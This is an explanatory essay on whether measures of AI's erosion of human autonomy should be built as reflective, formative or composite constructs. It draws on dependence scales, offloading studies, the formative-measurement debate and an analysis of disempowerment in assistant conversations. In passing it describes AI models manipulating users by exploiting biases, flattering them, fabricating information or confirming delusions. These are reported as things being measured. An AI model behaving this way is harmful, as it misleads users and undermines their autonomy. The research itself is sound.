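# Should measures of AI's erosion of human autonomy be built as formative or reflective constructs?

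## What the metrics measure and what formative and reflective mean

Autonomy erosion is a loss, through use of AI, in a person's ability or practice of forming beliefs, judging and acting for themselves. Researchers dispute the exact definition, but academic groups and AI companies already score parts of it. Suppose one such group finds that regular users of an AI assistant report distress when they cannot reach it, send the messages it drafts without editing them, and do worse than other people on a test taken without it. Whether it makes sense to combine these findings into a single score depends on how they relate. They could be signs of one condition, as fever and aching limbs are signs of influenza, and specialists in measurement would then call the score reflective. They could also be separate losses, any of which a person may suffer without the other two. The score would then be a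 total of those losses, which specialists call formative.

### Dependence, offloading and manipulation

Dependence is a state in which a person functions badly or feels distress without AI. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, note that most existing scales take their markers of addiction from older technologies such as the smartphone. They define dependence in students broadly, as a persistent pattern of excessive reliance in which mood, coursework, higher-order thinking and self-control all become contingent on AI. This definition covers both the unease of a student cut off from a chatbot and the habit of asking the chatbot before thinking, which other researchers would classify as offloading.

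Offloading means handing a mental task to AI instead of doing it oneself, though the idea is older than AI. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) starts from the work of the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, who define offloading as using physical action to lower the mental demand of a task. Counting on one's fingers and setting a reminder both fit this definition, but few people would say that either reduces autonomy. Generative AI has changed the kind of work people can offload. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* contrasts search engines, which take over memory, and calculators, which take over computation, with generative AI, which can take over reasoning, evaluation and building an argument. The paper also distinguishes dependent from autonomous offloading, because the same act can help one person and harm another.

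Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats it as a subset of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up to the listener's scrutiny, while a manipulator exploits biases or misrepresents information to avoid that scrutiny. The paper separates the harm in the attempt, which exists even if the attempt fails, from the harm in the outcome, which occurs when someone's beliefs or actions change against their own interest. Dependence is a condition of a person, offloading is something a person does, and manipulation is something a model does to a person. A score that added all three would mix facts about people with facts about software.

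### Four kinds of data

Researchers most often measure dependence with questionnaires. Wu and colleagues' AIDep-22 has 22 statements that students rate from 1 to 5. Some are about distress ("I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI"), some about delegation, and one about a decline in the student's own ability to analyse and solve problems. That item records students' opinions of whether their ability has declined, but doesn't test the ability itself.

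Usage logs record behaviour, but a chat log seldom shows what the user did next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an automated analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, therefore mostly rates the potential for harm. In one cluster, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to more than 100 exchanges and appeared to send the drafts word for word or nearly so. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used more detailed logs, recording the keystrokes and screens of 40 software developers. It estimated the steps an average developer would have needed without AI and scored the share of those steps that the tool saved. The score averaged 0.451 for developers with one hour for the task and 0.308 for those with four, as expected if time pressure increases reliance. Self-reported mental load hardly differed between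 the groups. Developers under pressure kept a larger share of AI-written code (0.152 against 0.052), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Three plausible measures of reliance therefore gave different results for the same people.

Experiments can show what AI use causes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants 15 fraction problems, let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant for the first 12, and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers screened participants, since a weak solver could pass the screen with the assistant's help. A second experiment fixed this by using an unaided pretest and found a smaller gap, with 71% for the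 AI group and 77% for the control group. In studies with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues measured what they call efficacy. They asked participants to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, and compared the shift with that of people who had only read information cards.

The fourth kind of data comes from the model's replies alone. Human or automated raters label the replies for manipulative tactics, and the count measures the model's propensity to use them. DarkBench, a benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues list among earlier work, covers patterns such as flattery and ploys to keep a user engaged. In the DeepMind experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed, so rating replies cannot replace measuring effects on people.

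### Constructs, indicators and alpha

A construct is what the builder of a metric wants to measure, as distinct from the score. An indicator is an observed quantity that goes into the score. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of melancholia, which clinicians cannot observe directly and instead assess through indicators such as low mood, tiredness and disturbed sleep. A latent variable is the unobserved quantity in a statistical model that an analyst infers from indicators.

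AI evaluation now uses the same vocabulary. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's mathematical ability as a construct and sets two requirements for benchmarks meant to measure it. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history trivia benchmark. If all the scores correlate equally, they are evidence of general benchmark performance rather than mathematical ability in particular.

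Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The set of cases it is computed over needs stating here, because questionnaire answers correlate across people while ratings of replies correlate across models, and results from one set do not carry over to the other. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make this point about personality tests in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*: psychologists calibrate the items on a defined human population, and nobody has established what a language model's score means.

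Cronbach's alpha condenses the correlations among a set of indicators into one figure. With k indicators on a common scale and an average correlation of r between them, the standardised form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A high alpha on a long questionnaire is weak evidence that one condition underlies the answers, because alpha rises with the number of indicators as well as with the correlations between them. The full AIDep-22 has an alpha of 0.87, although its four dimensions (emotional, functional, cognitive, and loss of control) correlate with one another at only 0.21 to 0.26. With 22 items, an average correlation of about 0.23 between items is enough to produce an alpha of 0.87.

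### The three equations

Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, sets the competing models side by side. The reflective model is

y = Λη + ε

Here y is the list of observed indicators, η (eta) is the latent variable, Λ (capital lambda) holds the loadings, which measure how strongly η affects each indicator, and ε (epsilon) is the list of errors, one per indicator. The construct causes the indicators, so if the assistant's users have one underlying condition and it worsens, the change should show in their distress, their unedited drafts and their test results together.

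If every variable is scaled to have variance 1 and the errors are uncorrelated with η and with one another, two indicators correlate only because both depend on η, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore imply correlations of 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7), 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6) and 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6). The average is about 0.49, which makes alpha about 0.74. Dropping the weakest indicator lowers alpha to 0.72, but the other two still measure the same condition, a little less precisely.

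The causal-indicator model turns the arrow round:

η = γ′x + ζ

The x are observed causes of the latent variable. Each cause's coefficient in γ (gamma) is the expected change in η when that cause rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The prime mark means that one multiplies each x by its coefficient and adds up the results. The disturbance ζ (zeta) covers all unmeasured causes of η.

Socioeconomic status is the standard example of a formative construct. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) defines it as a person's overall standing in a society's stratification system, with education, income and occupational prestige as its causal indicators. A pay rise raises someone's standing, but gaining standing through marriage, for instance, doesn't add to their years of schooling. Inherited wealth and family connections may also affect standing, and their effects are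 part of the disturbance term ζ if they aren't measured.

The composite has no such remainder:

c = w′x

The score c is the sum of the components x, weighted by w. An index is a composite built for ranking or monitoring. Edwards and Bagozzi use socioeconomic status as an example here too, this time treating it as only a combination of occupation, education and income.

Writers use "formative" for both of these models. According to Bollen and Bauldry, the marketing scholars who introduced the term in 1982 meant composites, and later writers extended it to causal indicators. Even careful work now conflates the two. Avila and colleagues write the formative equation with a disturbance term, yet describe the construct as formed by the indicators researchers select. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* lists, in one column of a table, both that indicators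 cause a formative construct and that they determine it completely. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* also conflates the models in discussing addiction, a close older parallel to AI dependence. It gives the formative model an error term but then describes the approach as "measurement by fiat", a phrase that fits only a composite.

The disturbance term, ζ, distinguishes the causal-indicator model from the composite. With ζ in the equation, two people with identical schooling, income and jobs can still differ in standing, because standing is more than the items on the list. Without it, they have the same score by definition. Adding wealth to the list shrinks ζ in the causal-indicator model but leaves the construct unchanged, whereas adding it to a composite defines a new score. Bollen and Bauldry expect the coefficients of causal indicators to hold steady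 whichever consequence of η the analyst studies, and treat a shift as a sign that the model is wrong. The weights of a composite may change with the outcome, or the builder may set them in advance.

The causal-indicator model is also harder to estimate. Kruasom points out that an analyst who has data only on the causes of η generally cannot recover their coefficients. The analyst also needs data on some of η's effects, such as how highly other people rate the person's status. Some theorists doubt that either formative model counts as measurement.

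The two formative equations don't require the x to correlate. Three uncorrelated components have an average correlation of 0, and so an alpha of 0, but they may still make a sound index. In *Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales*, Jarvis gives the example of a researcher who counts an insurance agent's contacts with a customer. The agent may call to sell more of the same policy, describe a new one, or keep the customer from cancelling. An agent who calls for one reason has little cause to call for the others, but all the calls belong in the count. The same could be true of the assistant's users. If distress, unedited drafts and poor test results occur in different people, alpha will be near zero, but an index of the three will still record how much loss there is among the users.

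### What the choice changes in practice

Choosing the wrong model does the most damage when items are deleted. Questionnaire developers routinely drop items that correlate poorly with the rest, which is reasonable for a reflective scale. But in a formative measure with three uncorrelated components of equal weight and variance, dropping one removes a third of the score's variance and leaves a whole category of harm unmeasured. Jarvis and two colleagues checked 1,192 constructs in four leading marketing journals from 1977 to 2000 and found that almost 30% had the wrong model, mostly because a construct defined as formative was modelled as reflective. Kruasom uses the term "construct drift" for a gradual version of this mistake, in which a researcher starts from a broad definition, prunes until only the items that correlate are left, and publishes the result under the original name. The same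 could happen to a measure of autonomy erosion if researchers dropped the unaided test because it correlated poorly with the self-reports, leaving a reliable measure of how people feel about their assistant.

Weights matter much less in a reflective scale than in a formative one. Avila and colleagues report that reweighting the items of a reflective scale barely changes the results when the items are many or closely correlated, so the items can simply be added. For formative measures, they found no consensus on how to combine the indicators. Changing the weights in a formative measure can change how people or AI systems rank, so whoever chooses the weights has to justify them.

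Evidence that supports one model can be irrelevant to another. Loadings, alpha and the fit of the model to the observed correlations are relevant to a reflective claim but do not prove it because, as Kruasom stresses, models with different causal directions can fit the same data equally well. For causal indicators, the relevant evidence is whether the list covers the construct and whether η relates to other variables as theory predicts. A composite needs a rationale for its components and weights, and a check on how much the score changes when either is changed. Jarvis adds that one kind of reliability still applies to formative measures, namely whether the same person gets a similar result when tested twice.

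An improvement also means something different under each model. Suppose the developer adds a prompt that makes users reread each draft before sending it, and unedited drafts fall by half while distress and unaided test results don't change. On a composite that gives unedited drafts a positive weight, the score has improved, and the improvement is real because the score is only a combination of its components. Under the reflective model, the prompt more likely changed a single symptom and left the underlying condition as it was, so a lower total would be misleading. Under the causal-indicator model, the latent variable falls only if sending unedited drafts was one of its causes, and to find out, the developer would have to look for a change in that variable's effects.

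## The dispute over whether formative measurement is measurement

Suppose a team adds up offloading, emotional reliance and lost skill and calls the sum "dependence on AI". Psychometricians have long argued over whether a formative score like this measures anything, usually with job satisfaction or socioeconomic status as the example. Guyon (2018, *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*) reports that most authors now reject formative measurement. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) subtitled their defence of it, *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, "A Minority Report". But the critics reject it for different reasons, and each reason would lead the team to a different metric.

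### Internal consistency

Sociologists had worked with causal indicators since the 1960s. In 1991 Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox made the case for them to psychologists and argued against the rule that good indicators should correlate. A causal-indicator model has no equation for its indicators, so they can correlate positively, negatively or not at all. For example, offloading and emotional reliance could correlate negatively if the people who use AI for work are mostly not the people who use it for company, and each could still add to dependence. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, quote Bollen and Lennox's warning that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

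Edwards (2011), a severe critic of formative measurement, accepts in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* that causal indicators need not correlate. On this point, he objects only to some researchers' inference that indicators with low correlations must be formative, since they may just be badly designed reflective items. A team whose dependence questionnaire has an alpha of 0.4 therefore can't fix it just by calling it formative.

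### Identification and the MIMIC model

A model is identified when the data allow only one value for each of its unknowns. Take dependence as a latent variable η with two causes, offloading (x₁) and emotional reliance (x₂):

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + ζ

Data on the causes alone consist of two variances and one covariance. The model takes all three as given, so they carry no information about γ₁, γ₂ or the variance of ζ. Adding more causes never helps, because the model also takes their variances and covariances as given, and each new cause adds an unknown coefficient. *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver* (Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom, 2015) points out that even with data on every cause for a whole population, an analyst could combine the causes in infinitely many ways, each giving a different latent variable.

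Now add one effect of dependence, y₁, and give η the same unit as y₁, so that y₁ = η + ε₁. Substituting the first equation gives

y₁ = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + (ζ + ε₁)

A regression of y₁ on the two causes now yields both coefficients. It leaves a single remainder, though, and the analyst can't tell how much of it comes from unmeasured causes of dependence (ζ) and how much from things that affect only y₁ (ε₁). A second effect, y₂ = βη + ε₂, solves this:

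y₂ = βγ₁x₁ + βγ₂x₂ + (βζ + ε₂)

Suppose the regression coefficients are 0.6 and 0.1 for y₁, and 0.3 and 0.05 for y₂. Then β is 0.5. If ε₁ and ε₂ are unrelated, the remainders of y₁ and y₂ vary together only because both contain ζ, and their covariance equals β times the variance of ζ. If the covariance is 0.2, the variance of ζ is 0.4, and the variances of ε₁ and ε₂ follow by subtraction. This is the MIMIC (multiple indicators, multiple causes) model, in which the x are the causes and the y are the indicators.

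β can be calculated from either cause, as 0.3/0.6 or as 0.05/0.1, and the two results must agree. Franke and colleagues call this the proportionality constraint. If dependence has half as much effect on y₂ as on y₁, everything that acts through dependence must also have half as much effect on y₂. In data from 204 business-school graduates, autonomy at work behaved as a proper causal indicator of "job perceptions" when the outcomes were job satisfaction and liking for one's supervisor, but it violated the constraint once the analysts added the intention to quit.

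The builder of a formative measure still has to find two effects of the construct. *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families*, a study of an intensive-care questionnaire, recommends using reflective indicators of the construct itself but accepts more distant outcomes as a substitute. For dependence on AI, agreement with "I could not manage without AI" might be a reflective indicator, and exam marks a distant outcome. Most of the dispute is about what happens when researchers use distant outcomes.

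### Interpretational confounding

Two hypothetical studies use the same measures of offloading and emotional reliance on the same students. One uses two exam scores as its effects, coded as marks lost, and the other uses two measures of loneliness. The table gives invented estimates of each study's weights and the resulting scores (leaving out ζ) for two students, each two standard deviations above average on one cause and average on the other.

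| | Effects: exam marks lost | Effects: loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on offloading | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Weight on emotional reliance | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Score of the heavy offloader | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Score of the emotionally reliant student | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Both studies would report the result as "dependence on AI", yet they rank the two students in opposite orders. The weights on the causes differ because they are estimated to best predict whichever outcomes the researcher supplied. Methodologists call it interpretational confounding when the data give a latent variable a different meaning from the one the researcher gave it in advance. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, argue that formative models are especially exposed to this problem. They also doubt that a formative construct can work as a "point variable", a single thing that stays the same whichever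 outcomes it is related to. They advise choosing reflective measures whenever possible.

Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replies that confounding appears when an analyst fits a wrong model with too few outcomes to reveal the error. If the analyst puts the exam marks and the loneliness measures into one model, with the weights above as effects on each outcome, offloading has six times as much effect on marks as on loneliness, and emotional reliance has one-sixth as much. No single η can produce both ratios, so the combined model will fit badly. The analyst learns that offloading and emotional reliance don't act through one condition, which is a finding about students and AI rather than a defect of causal indicators.

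Franke and colleagues' reanalysis of data on 331 films supports both sides. They treated the drawing power of a film's stars, director and producer as causes of its "personnel attractiveness". With the number of cinema screens as the outcome, star power had the largest weight, 0.20. With reviews and viewer ratings as the outcome, its weight was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, and only the director's power mattered. Each model fitted its own data well, but when they put all eight outcome measures into one model, the fit was very poor. The misspecification was therefore detectable, as Bollen holds, but a researcher who had collected only reviews would have missed it.

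Franke and colleagues also explain why the separate models fitted. Two nearly identical outcomes satisfy the proportionality constraint almost automatically, so using two exam papers or two loneliness scales hardly tests it. Bollen's defence supports a dependence score only if the score's builder collects outcomes that differ from one another.

Rhemtulla and colleagues concede that confounding arises only in misspecified models. Their more damaging objection is that if the model has effects good enough to identify dependence, those effects already measure it, and the causal indicators add nothing to the measurement. The indicators may still be worth studying as causes, for example to learn whether offloading leads to dependence. Researchers go wrong when they treat outcomes they only want to explain, such as exam marks and loneliness, as effects that are unrelated once dependence is held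 constant. Marks and loneliness may affect each other directly, so there is no reason to expect them to be unrelated.

After this exchange, the two sides disagree more about terminology than practice. Both want the model to include genuine effects of the construct, and both accept that its causes matter. Bollen's side applies the word "measure" to causes as well as effects, while Rhemtulla and colleagues would reserve it for effects.

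### Whether an attribute must cause its measurements

A philosophical argument underlies the statistical one. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that latent variable models make sense only if the latent variable exists independently of the model. The natural link between such a variable and questionnaire answers is causal, in that people answer differently because they differ in the attribute. Edwards applies this reasoning to formative measures, arguing that a score can't cause anything because it is only a record. Writing a higher income on a survey form doesn't raise anyone's social standing, although earning more might. Likewise, logging a count of delegated tasks doesn't make anyone dependent, though delegating the tasks may.

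Edwards adds that if a construct consists of its measures, they are parts of a whole, and parts don't cause the whole they belong to. Bollen and Diamantopoulos reply that such criticism confuses causal indicators with the components of a composite. Their reply answers the argument about parts but not the argument about inert records, for which Edwards offers a remedy. Researchers can measure offloading and emotional reliance with several reflective indicators each, then model these two latent facets, rather than the raw scores, as causes of general dependence. This keeps the causal path from the parts of people's behaviour to their overall state without claiming that recorded scores are causes.

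Taking several measures of each facet also allows the analyst to estimate measurement error, though it requires a longer questionnaire or more logging. A standard formative model has no error terms for its indicators, so using one means assuming that the log captured all of a person's offloading, including use on other devices. Edwards shows that this assumption biases the weights. Bollen and Diamantopoulos reject the criticism, and complain more generally that critics present problems common to all indicators as special faults of causal ones.

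Edwards's objection to mixing dimensions is harder to fix. Survey designers would reject a question that asked a manager for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, since nobody could tell which of the three the rating reflected. Adding up the answers to three separate questions produces a total that is just as ambiguous. On an autonomy measure, a student who can no longer write without AI could get the same total as one who writes well but panics when the service is down. Researchers couldn't tell these students apart by improving the error correction. The measure's builder can only publish the components alongside the total or drop the total.

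Guyon reaches a similar conclusion without Edwards's realism. Guyon holds that a psychological attribute exists only through manifestations that people can perceive. A feeling of being discriminated against shows in what someone says and does, so a researcher can model it as a latent variable. Exposure to discrimination is also real, but it is a fact about someone's circumstances, and Guyon would record it in an index without a disturbance term. Feeling manipulated by a chatbot and having received manipulative replies differ in the same way. The argument has a gap because Guyon sets aside MIMIC models, which applied researchers rarely use but which give the construct the manifestations Guyon requires. The objection therefore applies only to formative constructs without direct effects of their own.

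Realism also sets limits on reflective models. Borsboom and colleagues imagine John, who has a 0.70 probability of answering an arithmetic item correctly given his level of intelligence. This could mean either that John's answer would vary from one attempt to the next, or that 70% of people at his level always get the item right and 30% never do. The usual data, from many people tested once, can't distinguish these readings. So a dependence factor found across students explains how students differ, but doesn't show that one student's distress and delegation will rise together as that student grows more dependent. To claim that, a researcher must follow the same students over time.

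### Composites, networks and constructed measures

One response is to give up the latent variable. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* (2018) defends composites for concepts that people design, such as a company's marketing mix, rather than for abilities or attitudes that exist whether or not anyone studies them. Rhemtulla and colleagues note that a composite with weights fixed in advance can't suffer from interpretational confounding, because no outcome influences the weights. But whoever builds the composite gives up claims about causes. Borsboom (2006) makes this point about principal components, which are weighted sums of test scores and so can't explain those scores. Likewise, an autonomy index can't explain why its components are high.

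Indicators may also form a network, in which they affect one another directly. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list this kind of causal system among the legitimate alternatives to the reflective model. Someone who offloads essay writing may lose skill, become anxious about writing alone, and so offload more. The three would then correlate without any underlying condition, and correlations alone may not distinguish this network from a common cause. If each pair correlated at 0.4, a one-factor model with three loadings of about 0.63 would fit perfectly, as such a model can with any three indicators that correlate equally and positively. The two accounts do predict different effects from interventions such as the prompt to reread drafts. Under a common cause, the prompt should leave users' distress unchanged, whereas in a network the distress may also fall some weeks later, because the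 prompt has interrupted the loop.

Fitting a common-factor model to data that no common factor generated can also bias the estimated relations between constructs. In *Worse Than Measurement Error* (2020), Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom showed this with hypothetical examples and a reanalysis of real data. The bias could be severe even when the model fitted perfectly, and composites sometimes did better.

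Invented numbers show how this can happen. If the three indicators above each correlate at 0.3 with poor exam results, their sum correlates at 0.39. The factor model gives 0.47, because it treats whatever the indicators don't share as measurement error and corrects for it. If the indicators are separate parts of the problem, recorded without error, this correction is unwarranted and the factor model overstates the correlation by about a fifth.

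VanderWeele (2020) argues in *Constructed measures and causal inference* that formative models get the relation between score and reality wrong, and that reflective models wrongly assume a single quantity lies behind a score. He distinguishes a basic model, which only relates the indicators to a latent variable, from a structural model, which adds the assumption that the causal effects come from this latent variable alone. A good fit to the indicators' correlations supports the basic model but is not evidence for or against the structural one.

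VanderWeele's main example is social integration. Researchers scored it in 76,362 American nurses by adding up attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. The most integrated quarter had a 21% lower rate of new coronary heart disease than the least integrated quarter. Among the components, attending services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, but the researchers found no evidence of an association for the other three. VanderWeele says these associations may be confounded, but they make it doubtful that "social integration" as such affects the heart.

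VanderWeele nevertheless interprets the association between a total score and an outcome causally. In a hypothetical trial comparing dependence scores of 11 and 10, each person in one arm would receive a profile of offloading, distress and so on, drawn at random from the profiles of people who actually score 11. People in the other arm would receive profiles drawn the same way from those who score 10. If the analysis has controlled for all confounding, the regression coefficient equals the difference in outcome between the arms, among people alike on the control variables. Nobody could run this trial, and its result depends on which profiles are common. If only offloading harms exam marks, the score will appear harmful among students who mostly offload and harmless among people who mostly want company, and both results will be correct for their populations.

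Totals are easier to defend as outcomes. VanderWeele argues that a trial of a new chatbot design may average several harms, provided that the people who use the average consider the harms equally important. The average is then effectively an index.

### Socioeconomic status as a parallel

Psychologists have studied socioeconomic status for far longer than dependence on AI, but they still measure it inconsistently. In *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, Antonoplis (2022) found 147 different ways of measuring status in 152 articles from two decades, and 79.6% of the articles gave no theoretical definition. The results contradict one another. In 2016, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. If income and education both measure status, then higher-status people were more likely to vote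 for each candidate.

Antonoplis considers the formative model correct in theory for socioeconomic status but nearly unusable in practice, partly because of interpretational confounding. The model also rarely fits unless the outcomes depend mainly on status, and changing the indicators produces a different variable with the same name. A finding based on income may therefore seem not to replicate in a study that uses education, when the second study actually tested a different variable.

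Antonoplis also examines the remedy of asking people for an overall judgement. Edwards suggests that researchers might identify socioeconomic status this way, by asking people how high they are on the social ladder. But when people place themselves on such a ladder, some count their ethical values, spirituality and health. Black Americans place themselves higher on average than White Americans, despite scoring lower on every objective indicator in the data. A general item such as "I could not manage without AI" could fail in the same way if heavy users thought their habits normal and light users felt guilty about small lapses. The MIMIC model would still produce estimates, but its effect indicators would measure something other than dependence.

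Antonoplis proposes that researchers stop measuring socioeconomic status and study income, education and similar conditions separately, choosing each because a theory connects it to the outcome. They would keep "socioeconomic" as a heading to remind them what to consider. The case for separating the indicators of autonomy erosion is at least as strong, since the candidates include feelings, habits and test results, which may well have different consequences.

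### What each position asks of a builder

The positions lead to different instructions for a team that holds usage logs, questionnaire answers and unaided test results for the same users.

| Position | Instruction to the builder |
|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues | Choose reflective measures wherever possible. |
| Edwards | Measure each facet with several reflective indicators. Add a general construct only if it has direct indicators of its own. |
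| Borsboom and colleagues | Say what in the user produces the answers, and follow users over time before making claims about individuals. |
| Guyon | Model states that show in speech or behaviour as latent variables, and put exposure to AI conduct in an index. |
| Bollen and Diamantopoulos | Keep causal indicators, separate them from the components of composites, and test the whole model. |
| Rhemtulla and colleagues | Measure dependence by its effects and report offloading as a possible cause, or fix the weights and call the result a composite. |
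| VanderWeele | Report each item's association with the outcome, and read the total's association as an average over different profiles. |
| Antonoplis | Drop the total and study each component as its own construct. |

If the team can name two direct effects of dependence and trust them, it can satisfy Bollen and most of his critics with the same model, whatever they call it. Without such effects, it can still publish an index with weights fixed in advance. Guyon would accept that, as would Rhemtulla and colleagues, as long as the team doesn't present the index as measuring a hidden condition. The team shouldn't estimate the weights from exam marks and then use the score to compare how lonely two groups of users are.

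## Defining autonomy erosion and sorting its indicators

A team needs to write down a definition of autonomy erosion before it can choose among these models. The broad definition, a loss of either ability or practice, identifies the topic but is too loose to score. For example, an accountant who could still do her own taxes but lets an assistant do them every year has kept the ability but given up the practice. The team also needs to decide whose autonomy it is measuring, over what period, and whether the property it scores is a capacity, an outcome or a way of being influenced.

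### Whose autonomy

Researchers have proposed scores for models, conversations, people and institutions. HumanAgencyBench rates models by how often their replies support users' agency. Sharma and colleagues rate conversations, while dependence questionnaires and tests taken without AI rate people. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a collective decision if their members agree. It would track how these coalitions are distributed, how large the smallest ones are and who belongs to them.

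Suppose five officials decide by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, a majority that would be lost if any member left, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human. If two AI systems then get a vote each, a majority takes four of the seven votes. There are now 35 minimal coalitions, and only five of them contain no AI. The officials may reason as well as before, in which case a test of their unaided judgement would show no loss, but they have less control over the decisions.

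The choice of model also depends on the unit being measured. Kruasom illustrates this with digital capability. In an individual, it may be a latent ability that shows in many tasks, which suits a reflective model. In an organisation, it may be a bundle of equipment, staff skills, data governance and money, none of which can replace the others, which suits a composite. A similar distinction applies to autonomy. A nurse's ability to judge a dose without AI could plausibly cause her results on a range of test cases. A hospital's independence from AI requires staff who can work without it, records they can read without it and a contract that lets the hospital leave. These requirements need not share a cause, and averaging the nurses' test results would miss the records and the contract.

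### Outcomes and capacities in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their values, or their actions are out of line with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, or press them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. It might also draft a public comment that doesn't express their view, even though they have the facts right and know what matters to them.

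The definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities. The person with the bad comment could still have written a good one. A person can also lose a skill without losing any empowerment, as in Sharma and colleagues' example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. Lost skills count only if the person needs them to perceive accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values. Deference alone doesn't count either, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

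This approach has some odd consequences. A user who believes a wrong train time because the assistant made an honest mistake counts as slightly disempowered, though few people would say that her autonomy had suffered. A user who lets an assistant do all his thinking doesn't count as disempowered at all if it is always right about the facts and his values. Many people would consider him a clear case of eroded autonomy. The researchers don't keep strictly to outcomes either. When they explain that a person can be empowered in unfavourable circumstances, they write that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond". A definition based on how people are influenced would give different results again, because an assistant that flatters someone into a true belief has manipulated them without misinforming them.

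Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rate the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands, which exists whether or not the doctor abuses it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. Reality distortion potential is severe if the AI confirms delusions or fabricates information. Value judgement distortion potential is severe if the user systematically hands moral judgements to the AI, and action distortion potential is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. The reality ratings therefore depend mainly on the assistant's conduct, while the value and action ratings depend mainly on the user's. Although the definition concerns outcomes, the scales measure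 behaviour, so a high rating shows that a person was exposed to a risk, not that they came to harm.

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings on the other two scales were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on healthcare or on society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

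The researchers also looked for signs of actualised disempowerment, such as regret over a message or action taken on a false belief. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualised value judgement distortion. They consider these figures likely lower bounds, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so. Regret is also a weak measure of erosion because only people who can still tell their own judgement from the assistant's will feel it, so the count of regrets could fall as people lose that ability. Approval ratings can't replace it, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential on any of the three scales.

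None of these figures measures the share of people affected. If everyone had one conversation a day and severe reality distortion potential occurred at random, about 24% of users would encounter it at least once in a year. If it instead occurred only within one group, in every tenth conversation, that group would make up 0.76% of users. Both patterns are consistent with the observed rate. To tell them apart, a researcher must follow users across conversations, but privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts.

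Single transcripts also can't show erosion, because erosion is a change over time. The researchers expect small distortions to compound, because people who act on false beliefs or borrowed values end up in situations that reflect them. They examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 and found that disempowerment potential became more common. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the mix of people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, so the rate could have risen without any individual becoming less autonomous. To score erosion in a person, researchers need to measure that person at least twice or compare them with similar people who didn't use AI.

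### The counting rule as a composite

The topic rates count a conversation if any of its three potentials is moderate or severe. Let r, v and a stand for the reality, value and action ratings, each recoded as 1 if it is moderate or severe and 0 if not. The rule is then

D = 1 if r + v + a ≥ 1, otherwise D = 0

This rule is a composite with equal weights and a cut-off, and the number of conversations it flags depends on how much the three ratings overlap. For their qualitative analysis, Sharma and colleagues clustered 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 13,172 for action distortion. The rule would flag 13,172 conversations if these groups overlapped as much as possible and 28,255 if they didn't overlap at all.

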